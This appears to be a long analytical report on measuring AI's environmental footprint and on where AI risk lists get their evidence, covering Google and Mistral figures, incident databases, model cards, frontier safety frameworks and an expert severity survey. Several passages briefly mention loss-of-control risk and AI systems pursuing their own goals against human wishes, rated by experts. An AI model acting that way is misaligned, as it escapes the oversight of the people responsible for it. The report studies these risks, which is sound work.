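The choice of accounting method thus triples the result for the same machines, but it matters less for the trend. Google reported that electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold in the year to May 2025. Its market-based emissions factor fell by 30% over that period, while the location-based factor fell by only 6%. With location-based factors, the reduction would have been about 35-fold. Most of the reduction came from using less energy per prompt, which counts under either method.

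Mytton thinks the market-based figure makes sense for a total across a worldwide fleet, but he would also like location-based figures to show local effects. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's assessment, is more critical, arguing in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up the move away from fossil fuels.

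The disagreement is about what a purchase changes. If Google's contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the credit reflects a real cut in emissions. But if Google buys power from an existing dam, other customers get a dirtier mix and total emissions stay the same. A company-wide average of 94 grams doesn't show how much of each kind of purchase it includes.

### The dispute over five drops

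Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, covers the water that evaporates while cooling its data centres. The researchers calculated it by multiplying the energy the computers used, excluding data-centre overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. They didn't count the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

Google then described its result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres. The upper figure came from work co-authored by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, which included power-station water, so Google's comparison fails the equal-boundary check. According to PC Gamer, Ren told The Verge that the company was "just hiding the critical information".

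According to ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*, Google called the Riverside research "flawed" and said it wanted a repeatable way to compare the operation of AI systems. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley objected that the word "hiding" implies deliberate concealment. Google's paper does define its water figure as water for cooling, but not in the sentence that compares the figure with the older estimates, where readers most need the definition.

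The critics' correction is also smaller than some coverage suggests. ITdaily reported Ren's view that including indirect water brings the total to 50 millilitres per prompt. That is incompatible with Google's energy figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt. French power stations consume about 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to figures from the utility EDF that Léobet and colleagues cite. At that rate, indirect water adds 0.21 millilitres, for a total of about 0.47. At ten times the French rate, the total would be 2.3 millilitres. A total of 50 would require power stations to consume more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour.

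Leaving out power-station water could easily omit half of a prompt's water use or more, but it can't explain most of the gap between five drops and three tablespoons. The Riverside estimate was also for an older OpenAI model, GPT-3, running in Microsoft's data centres and giving medium-length replies. The dispute continued in November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, again reported that researchers put the real figure far higher.

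### Why Gemini and Mistral can't be ranked

Mistral published its figures a month before Google. A 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, produced 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres of water. A reader might conclude that Le Chat causes 38 times as much climate damage as Gemini and uses 173 times as much water.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt, length unpublished | Reply of 400 tokens |
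| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| Resource depletion | Not reported | 0.16 mg of antimony equivalent |
| Accounting for electricity | Market-based | Location-based |
| Water counted | Evaporation at data centres | Consumption including upstream stages |

Converting Google's carbon figure to location-based accounting cuts the gap from 38 times to about 12. Nobody outside the companies can work out how much of the remaining gap comes from longer replies, a larger model, less efficient machines or a wider boundary. Mistral AI found that environmental damage rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, so size alone could explain much of it. The water figures are even harder to reconcile because the companies measured different things. Gemini may well be the cleaner of the two, but these figures aren't enough to establish that or to measure the difference.

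Both companies left out users' devices. This omission barely affects the comparison, since a phone uses similar electricity whichever assistant it displays. The companies also accounted for electricity differently, which affects the comparison much more. A company that counts more of its damage looks worse beside one that counts less, which gives companies a reason to keep the boundaries of their assessments narrow.

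Mistral also reported totals of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its Large 2 model. It presented them as the footprint of training but said they applied "after 18 months of usage", so it isn't clear whether they include use. If they cover only training, the carbon total equals the emissions from about 18 billion replies at 1.14 grams each. Including training would then double the emissions per reply if the model produced that many replies, and more than double them if it produced fewer. Mistral called the study a first approximation, partly because reliable data on chip manufacturing didn't exist.

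### What companies have disclosed since

Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that the largest American AI companies disclose almost no data on their greenhouse gas emissions, according to a summary in Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Google Cloud's public summary still gave the 2025 results in July 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours and about 0.3 millilitres of water. He didn't say what those figures included, so nobody can compare them with Google's.

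Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, gives outside estimates for models whose owners publish no measurements. The group tests open models on known hardware, then estimates a closed model's energy use from the open models that perform most like it. The estimates include idle machines, hardware manufacturing and data-centre construction, but not yet water.

Its default setting assumes that gas generators at the data centre supply the power and emit 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity for Google's median prompt would emit 0.15 grams, almost seven times the market-based figure. The default would not describe Google's average supply well, but users can change it. Gas turbines also pollute the air nearby, which a carbon figure does not measure.

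### Exclusions stated openly

Léobet and colleagues put the pre-training of Lucie 7B at 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Manufacturing accounted for almost half of the supercomputer section's emissions, because French electricity emits so little carbon. They also set out what they had not counted and usually why:

- inference, because they did not yet have real usage to measure;
- failed runs and earlier experiments, which they say probably makes the total too low by an unknown amount;
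- the building, which is more than 50 years old, and the work of staff;
- water used to generate electricity, which they plan to add in a second version.

They left the water consumed by power stations out of the headline figure, but published enough data for a reader to estimate it. The training run used about 520 megawatt-hours of electricity. At EDF's rate of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity consumed about 450 cubic metres of water, six times the 76 cubic metres they attribute to cooling.

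The Lucie researchers also left out fine-particle pollution and ionising radiation, judging both "marginal" without calculating either. This omission is harder to defend. When Falk and colleagues assessed BLOOM, which also trained on French electricity, they found that its particle pollution used the yearly allowance of nearly 100 people, and its climate impact that of 53. The two studies differ in method and hardware, so this doesn't prove that particle pollution was important for Lucie, but it does show that it should have been calculated.

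Léobet and colleagues also declined to rank Lucie against Llama 2 7B, a model of similar size from Meta. Meta's published figure was about 31 tonnes, higher than Lucie's 21 even though it excluded manufacturing. But Lucie's total was low more because it trained on French electricity, which emits 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, than because the training was efficient. At 345 grams, the average for the grids that supply Google, Lucie's electricity alone would have produced about 180 tonnes.

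Coignion and colleagues estimated that specialised services would generate about 7 billion videos in 2026, using 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitting 124,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They call the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out sound generation, streaming to viewers and storage on social media, each of which would add to the environmental damage.

Including the missing stages would raise the total, but 124,300 tonnes is not a guaranteed minimum, because the number of training runs and the carbon intensity of the electricity are assumptions that could be too high or too low. Across the researchers' 10,000 simulations, the high-end estimate of emissions was 17 times the low-end one. They also assumed that each chip makes one video at a time, although making several together could save a little energy.

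### Rebound effects

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes a service cheaper or more attractive, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving. If the energy per video falls by half and people make 50% more videos, total energy falls by only a quarter. If they make three times as many, it rises by half.

An attributional LCA leaves out the rebound effect because it describes the damage linked to a product at a given level of use. The rebound is a difference between the world with the efficiency gain and the world without it, and nobody can observe both. A consequential LCA can include it, but the analyst has to predict prices, demand and what people would otherwise have done. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) say AI can spread environmental damage beyond its own use of resources through effects such as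 rebound and path dependence, in which early investments make it difficult to change course later. They acknowledge that such effects are hard to quantify.

Total use and emissions can rise even as efficiency improves, as they have at Google. The energy used per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the number of tokens that Google's AI products processed each month rose about 330-fold, according to company figures cited by Coignion and colleagues. Schön and colleagues report that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency gains and more purchases of renewable power.

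None of this proves a rebound. The models also became more capable, so use might have grown almost as fast without the efficiency gains, and Google's total includes much besides AI. To measure any rebound, a researcher would have to separate the use that efficiency caused from the use that would have happened anyway.

Effects outside the assessment's boundary can also reduce damage. Coignion and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for an average large-budget film, including sets, generators and travel. At that rate, all the AI videos in their 2026 estimate account for about the same emissions as 44 such films. If AI clips replaced that much filming each year, the savings would match the services' direct emissions. But studios often add generated clips to footage they have shot anyway, which adds the AI emissions to those from filming. The researchers did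 not measure this balance or the jobs that animators and film crews could lose.

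## Where lists of AI risks get their evidence

Someone who ranks the wider risks of AI has to start from a list, whereas a life-cycle analyst can start from physical flows such as electricity and copper. The list is usually compiled from earlier publications, news reports, developers' own documents or existing tests. Gaps in those sources carry over to the list, so it can be biased towards some dangers before anyone has rated them.

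### Published frameworks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks taken from other people's lists. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe extracting 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Their initial search returned 17,288 records, from which they read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and users later suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

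The researchers sorted the entries by trying to fit each one into an existing classification of language-model risks, which had six broad areas. They changed the categories when entries didn't fit, then tried again. The entries that most often didn't fit were about failures of AI systems themselves, security attacks, and failures of governance such as a race between developers. The final version has seven domains and 24 narrower types of risk. The 272 experts in the Delphi study rated these 24 types.

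This method adds a category only if a qualifying document already describes the risk. Slattery and colleagues excluded non-English documents because they lacked the resources to translate them. They also excluded documents about a single sector or kind of risk because they wanted broad classifications. A harm that only hospital specialists write about could therefore be missing. Slattery and colleagues advise readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnosis, to consult specialist lists too.

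The team also couldn't place 219 of the 1,725 entries in any domain, because the entries lacked detail or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk. When the team classified risks by cause, they found the phrase "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to use. Such damage is serious, but it is harder to describe precisely than a leaked password.

The average document covers eight of the 24 types of risk, so anyone who borrows one typical list would start without two-thirds of them. The most thorough document covers 20.

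### Why frequent mention doesn't show importance

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint updated in March 2025 to cover 65 documents, gives a fuller breakdown of an earlier version of the repository. It reports both how many entries each type of risk has and how many documents mention it.

| Type of risk | Share of all entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
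| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 3% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |
| Interactions among several AI systems | 3% | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | Under 1% | 3% |

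Toxic content has more entries than discrimination, but only about half as many documents mention it. One reason could be how finely authors divide a subject. An author who lists hate speech, pornography and violent material separately adds three entries, while one who writes "bias" adds one.

Counting documents avoids that problem, but authors also borrow from each other. The collection includes several related versions of the classification that the MIT team started from, so a harm that appears in all of them is counted several times. Some frameworks also draw on incident records. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), two of the nine frameworks added that December were built from such records, one from 499 failures of generative AI and the other from 135 chatbot incidents. If such a framework and an incident database include the same harm, both may be relying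 on the same news stories.

Even a perfect count would only show what authors write about. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't capture how likely or severe the risks are. They found that 62% of the risks arise after a system's release and 13% before it, but they decline to say whether that balance is right, because that depends on evidence outside their review.

A low count is equally hard to interpret. Only two of the 74 documents mention AI welfare, perhaps because most authors doubt that an AI system can be harmed or because they never considered the question. Slattery and colleagues think the subject deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. Their argument rests on uncertainty about sentience, so its strength doesn't depend on how many documents mention AI welfare.

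### Incident databases

Incident databases record events in which AI has caused harm or nearly did. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues write in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. By January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports.

Before an event can appear in the database, somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to an AI system, and a journalist usually has to write about it. People who never learn that a program has harmed them can't start that process. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents events that grab attention or fit current debates, so a harm's share of the entries doesn't show how common it is.

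Hoffmann suspects that one under-represented kind of harm is "integration harm", which occurs when a system works as intended but fits its setting poorly. For example, a scheduling program at Starbucks matched staffing to expected customer numbers and left workers with unpredictable hours and pay.

ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, caused a less visible problem after the Chicago police introduced it in 2016. An evaluation in 2024 found that it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. Someone who waited longer for help could not have known that the gunfire detector was responsible, because the pattern is visible only when researchers examine many calls together.

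The number of incidents also doesn't show how many people suffered. One entry may cover a single injury, while another covers a news story that combines many cases. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) acknowledges that MIT's incident data assigns each event to only one domain, even if it fits several. If a chatbot gives a patient false information and also leaks her medical records, the totals by domain include either the misinformation or the loss of privacy, but not both.

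A database of past incidents leaves out harms that have never happened, and the lack of past cases is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people is one in 100 each year. The chance of five years without such an attack is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so the database would most likely contain no examples after five years, even though the expected loss would be 10,000 deaths a year.

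Databases still have good reason to record only harm directly linked to an AI system. Investigators can follow such an event step by step and see which safeguard failed. To include gradual harms such as weaker friendships, they would have to estimate what would have happened without AI, and the database would then mix observed events with estimates.

Even cases of direct harm can be hard to explain. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that errors, malfunctions or bias in AI systems contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, outsiders couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm.

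### What developers write about their own models

Developers have seen their models fail in ways that outsiders haven't seen. Many publish a model card, which describes a model's uses and limits. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections still contained the website's unfilled template. About 2% of all the cards (9,668) described any risks. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied from one card to another. Removing the repetition left 2,863 distinct risks.

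They then compared all the mentions, copies included, with 967 risks from an early version of the MIT repository and the 869 recorded incidents.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
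| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly mentioned discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures and limits (37%). These two domains also made up about half of the incidents. Developers rarely mentioned malicious use of any kind, but fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents.

Rao and colleagues think developers and researchers both underestimate harms that depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Developers also tend to describe such risks too vaguely to help anyone prevent them. The developers of one text-to-video model warned in its model card that it "outputs realistic faces". That could refer to fake videos like those used to swindle immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, but also to many other uses.

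Each column's percentages add up to 100%, so listing dozens of minor faults, such as trouble with one dialect or with blurry images, lowers the share for fraud even if developers warn about fraud as often as before. GPT-4o's classifications matched human ones in 84% of a sample of 50 risks, so classification errors could explain the three-point difference between developers and incidents on misinformation, but are unlikely to explain the 18-point difference on malicious use.

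Some omissions from model cards are reasonable. A developer who shares a small model for translating Icelandic has little reason to discuss election interference. A model card is supposed to help people use one model properly, and a warning that the model fails on texts longer than 128 tokens does that better than a paragraph about the future of work. The omissions become a problem when someone combines thousands of cards and treats the result as a survey of AI's dangers.

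The share of model cards with a risk section also fell, from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adapted from older ones, and that their developers reuse the original text or leave the section out.

### What ethics tests measure

A list that includes only harms researchers can already test for depends on which tests they chose to develop. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) examined 791 measures from 257 academic papers. For each measure, they asked which part of an AI system it tests, what hazard (a condition that could lead to harm) it could reveal, and what harm might follow.

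If a bank's program approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 42% from another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the 0.8 that many analysts use as a warning level. The ratio shows a hazard, a lower approval rate for one group. It doesn't show how many rejected applicants the bank should have accepted, or whether any of them lost a home or a business as a result.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users later experienced. Such measurements can still be useful. A bank can compare approval rates before it releases a program, but it can observe harm only after some has occurred.

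Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust accounted for about 90% of the 791 measures, while sustainability had 17. None addressed violence that technology makes easier, or cultural, socioeconomic or political harm. Economists routinely measure wages and job losses, so the absence of such measures from computing papers doesn't mean these harms can't be quantified.

The papers also covered slow harms poorly. Apart from a few that tracked energy use or emissions, they didn't discuss how to use their measures for long-term monitoring. Only 27% of the measures came with any criterion for judging the result. Without one, a tester can record that users accepted 80% of a program's suggestions but can't tell whether this means they trusted it too much.

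The review's main search ended in August 2023 and covered computing papers tied to ethical principles, so it misses later tests of general-purpose models and most tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### What frontier safety frameworks cover

The companies that build the most capable models test for those dangers under documents known as frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company gives it the closest tracking:

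- there is a plausible route from the AI capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure capabilities that closely track that harm;
- the harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- the outcome would not be achievable, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

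Three areas met the conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Biased lending would probably fail the fourth condition, because lenders discriminated long before AI, and a gradual loss of jobs might fail the fifth. Under the second condition, a risk counts only if there are tests for it. OpenAI softens this by keeping a second list of research areas, which it studies until it can measure them properly.

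European Union law now requires a somewhat broader list. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and the environment, but they have more discretion over which of these to assess in full.

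OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the code and a similar California law. It covers only the four mandatory risks, and its methods for some are much more developed than for others.

| Risk in the EU code | Status in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Assessment described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three levels of capability |
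| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three levels of capability |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research area | Threat models still in development |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities in research | Three levels, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | In neither list | No levels yet |

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three of the code's four risks but not for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release often catches influence campaigns better than testing it beforehand. That is plausible, since a campaign depends on fake accounts and an audience as well as on a model. But a comparison based on OpenAI's estimates could only list manipulation, without a probability or severity to compare with the other risks.

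The choice of threshold also excludes some harms. OpenAI's 2026 definition of severe harm gives only two figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and either must result from a single incident. If separate scams cost a million people $1,000 each, the losses would also total $1 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 threshold is far higher, so an accident that killed 500 people would meet the 2026 threshold but not the 2025 one. OpenAI (2026) says the 2025 framework is still the foundation of its approach and goes beyond legal requirements in places.

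Other companies made similar choices. In early 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and some also considered persuasion or deception (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the companies read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its five conditions.

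Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that this focus on advanced capabilities neglects current dangers and gradual damage such as large-scale discrimination or weaker democratic norms. Their first draft had the same focus, and they broadened it after workshops with outside experts. The new version includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption but still leaves out environmental harm, which they mention in a footnote. They chose these categories partly because most company and government policies already included them, so a harm missing from those policies can be left out of later lists too.

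OpenAI defends its high threshold as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and points out that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Events have strengthened that defence. In April 2025 the company judged that its best models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the most dangerous level of cyber ability in its forthcoming Astra model. Tests can give that kind of warning before there is any attack for an incident database to record.

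### Gaps in opposite directions

The next table compares the 65 documents in the MIT preprint, the 869 incidents and OpenAI's 2026 framework. It has no exact figure for incidents involving cyberattacks and weapons, but scams (15% of all incidents) and disinformation or surveillance (7%) account for nearly all of the incidents involving malicious use.

| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Share of incidents | Category in OpenAI's framework |
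|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 15% | No |
| Leaks of private information | 59% | 7% | No |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 51% | 7% | Partly, as manipulation |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | Under 1% | Yes, as loss of control |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | Very few | Yes |

A ranking based on incidents would put scams far above AI-assisted weapons, while one based on OpenAI's framework might not include scams at all. This difference doesn't make either source wrong, because the database covers systems people had already used by January 2025, and the framework is meant to help a company decide whether a new model is safe to release.

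Hoffmann argues from the incident record that harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one task. This is a good reason not to regulate only the largest models. It's much weaker evidence about what those models might do in future, because simple systems have had more time to cause incidents.

A list that combined the two sources would include scams and weapons but still largely miss environmental harm. More than a third of the documents mention this harm, and life-cycle assessments can measure much of it. But socioeconomic and environmental harms together make up only 4% of incidents, and OpenAI's framework has no category for the environment. Emissions build up gradually from many models and data centres, so they rarely produce a newsworthy incident, and testing what a model can do won't reveal them.

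## Rating different harms on one severity scale

The 24 types of risk in the MIT repository include the environmental harm that incident databases and OpenAI's framework mostly miss. Comparing risks even on a complete list still requires a way to weigh a polluted river against a leaked medical record or a stolen election. The Delphi study of 272 experts used a severity scale, on which raters assign each harm to one of several ordered levels with written thresholds. Whoever writes the thresholds has to decide how large a financial loss is as severe as a given number of deaths, and those decisions affect which risks rank highest.

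### How the experts rated severity

Saeri and colleagues accepted panelists with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The panel came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew well, so up to 163 people could rate lack of transparency, but only 34 could rate environmental harm.

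The first round took place in September 2025, and the experts could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they considered each level by 2030, and they did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept these descriptions short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular number, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

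The scale covers ten areas of harm, four of which appear below. The other six are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, and human and civil rights.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
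| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
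| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* page explains that the group calculates average severity by multiplying each severity level by its probability and adding the results. For example, if an expert gives a risk a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5, its average severity is 2.55.

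### The highest-rated risks

Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
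| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system acting against human wishes. The categories overlap, so an expert worried about AI-designed viruses could give both a higher score.

In the study's best-known finding, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with pragmatic mitigations, they gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference point, and they caution that small changes to the thresholds could push a risk above or below it.

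They also warn against combining the 18 figures into one. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But one event could count under several headings, and a race between developers could make many of the other risks more likely. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the highest single figure. The experts did not estimate the combined probability.

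The panel may also have been more worried than other informed people. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated only their own fields. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

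The public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The two guidelines the study cites for this are for dams, and engineers apply them by estimating how many people would die if a particular dam failed. The panel's 10% is an opinion, and it also covers outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a $100 billion loss. The guidelines weren't written for that kind of number, though it could still justify stronger precautions.

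It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. In a reply to Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would not change much, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

One expert had the same difficulty with a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant. The expert wondered whether to count all the resulting deaths or only the additional deaths compared with the most likely alternative, an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance might not cover. The survey left such choices to each rater.

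### How many dollars match a death

Placing two harms on the same severity level treats them as equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede that some of their pairings may be wrong. Their scale puts authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, on the same level as 1 million deaths, but they suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million. Some philosophers doubt that such harms can be compared at all, but ranking them requires a comparison.

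The scale isn't consistent in how it weighs deaths against money either. Dividing the financial threshold at the start of each level by the number of deaths gives an implied amount of money per death, which differs between levels.

| Where the level starts | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
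| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The scale treats one death as equivalent to $1 million in losses at its lower levels, but to only $100,000 at the catastrophic level. Keeping the rate at $1 million would have required a catastrophic threshold of $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. The lower threshold makes it easier for mainly financial risks, such as fraud, to count as catastrophic.

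The top level also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1.1 million people would score 5, and so would human extinction. Harm beyond the first million deaths doesn't affect the score, so the scale omits most of the harm from the worst outcomes.

Averaging the severity levels adds another distortion because it treats every step between levels as the same size. Suppose risk A is certain to kill 100 people, while risk B has an even chance of killing nobody or just over a million. A scores 4 and B scores 3, although A's expected death toll is 100 and B's is about 500,000.

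The researchers reduce this problem by publishing the chance of catastrophe as well as the average severity, and the two measures rank the risks differently. The chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations, so it was about 17% under business as usual. That is higher than the 12.8% for false information, yet false information is in the top five by average severity and AI pursuing its own goals is not. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* page, an interactive version of the results, sorts risks by catastrophic ratings unless users switch to the average, and false information is not in the top five in that default order.

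### A $50 billion loss

In an early version of the scale, a loss of $10 billion counted as catastrophic. Six experts tested the survey by talking through their answers aloud, and participants objected that the threshold was too low. Cybercrime alone may already cost more than $10 billion a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided it would make the survey harder to complete without making it much more precise.

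The gap is large enough to affect the ranking. An expert who expects a 20% chance of a $50 billion loss has to put that 20% under either "severe" or "catastrophic". The choice changes the expert's average by 0.2, while first and fifth place in the ranking are only 0.05 apart. The effect on the panel's average would be smaller if only some raters faced the problem or if they made different choices.

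Losses that build up slowly are similarly hard to rate. Commenters on scams, misinformation and cyberattacks put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and said that scams and cyberattacks have already passed it on that reading. But the question, as MIT FutureTech reproduces it, is how likely each level of harm is to occur over the next five years, with no instruction on whether experts should add up millions of separate losses or imagine one disaster.

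Another expert objected to counting losses without the accompanying gains. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total. That loss would count as catastrophic on the scale even if society as a whole was flourishing.

### Only the worst area counts

MIT FutureTech also told experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A hypothetical attack in which criminals use AI to steal $1 billion from banks would score 4, and it would still score 4 if they also published the medical records of 2 million people and left several cities without power.

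This rule avoids counting the same damage twice and spares experts from weighing ten areas against each other. But once one area has set the level, equal or lesser damage in the other nine doesn't change the result. The rule therefore rates risks that do great damage of one kind as more severe than risks that do moderate damage of many kinds, such as discrimination, which can deprive people of income, health care and legal rights at the same time.

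### AI welfare and animals

The study's treatment of AI welfare shows how a scale can exclude a harm that is already on the list. Of the 272 experts, 48 said they knew the subject well enough to rate it. The survey defined AI welfare as "ethical considerations regarding the treatment of potentially sentient AI entities", which is a subject of debate and doesn't specify who might suffer or how. No area of harm covered AI systems, so experts had to adapt the area for human and civil rights.

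The experts' comments suggest that they weren't all rating the same thing. One considered harm to the systems themselves and thought it more than 99.999% likely that no such harm would occur, but wrote that in the remaining cases developers might instantly cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming to date. Another thought that current systems very probably had no welfare to protect, and worried instead that people who believed otherwise would make harmful decisions. A third ranked the neglect of AI welfare among the three greatest dangers.

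An average of such answers doesn't measure any one risk. Even an expert who understood the question perfectly also couldn't express the factory-farming view on this scale. A one-in-a-million chance of level 5, with level 1 in every other case, gives an average of 1.000004, whether the suffering equalled a million human deaths or a trillion.

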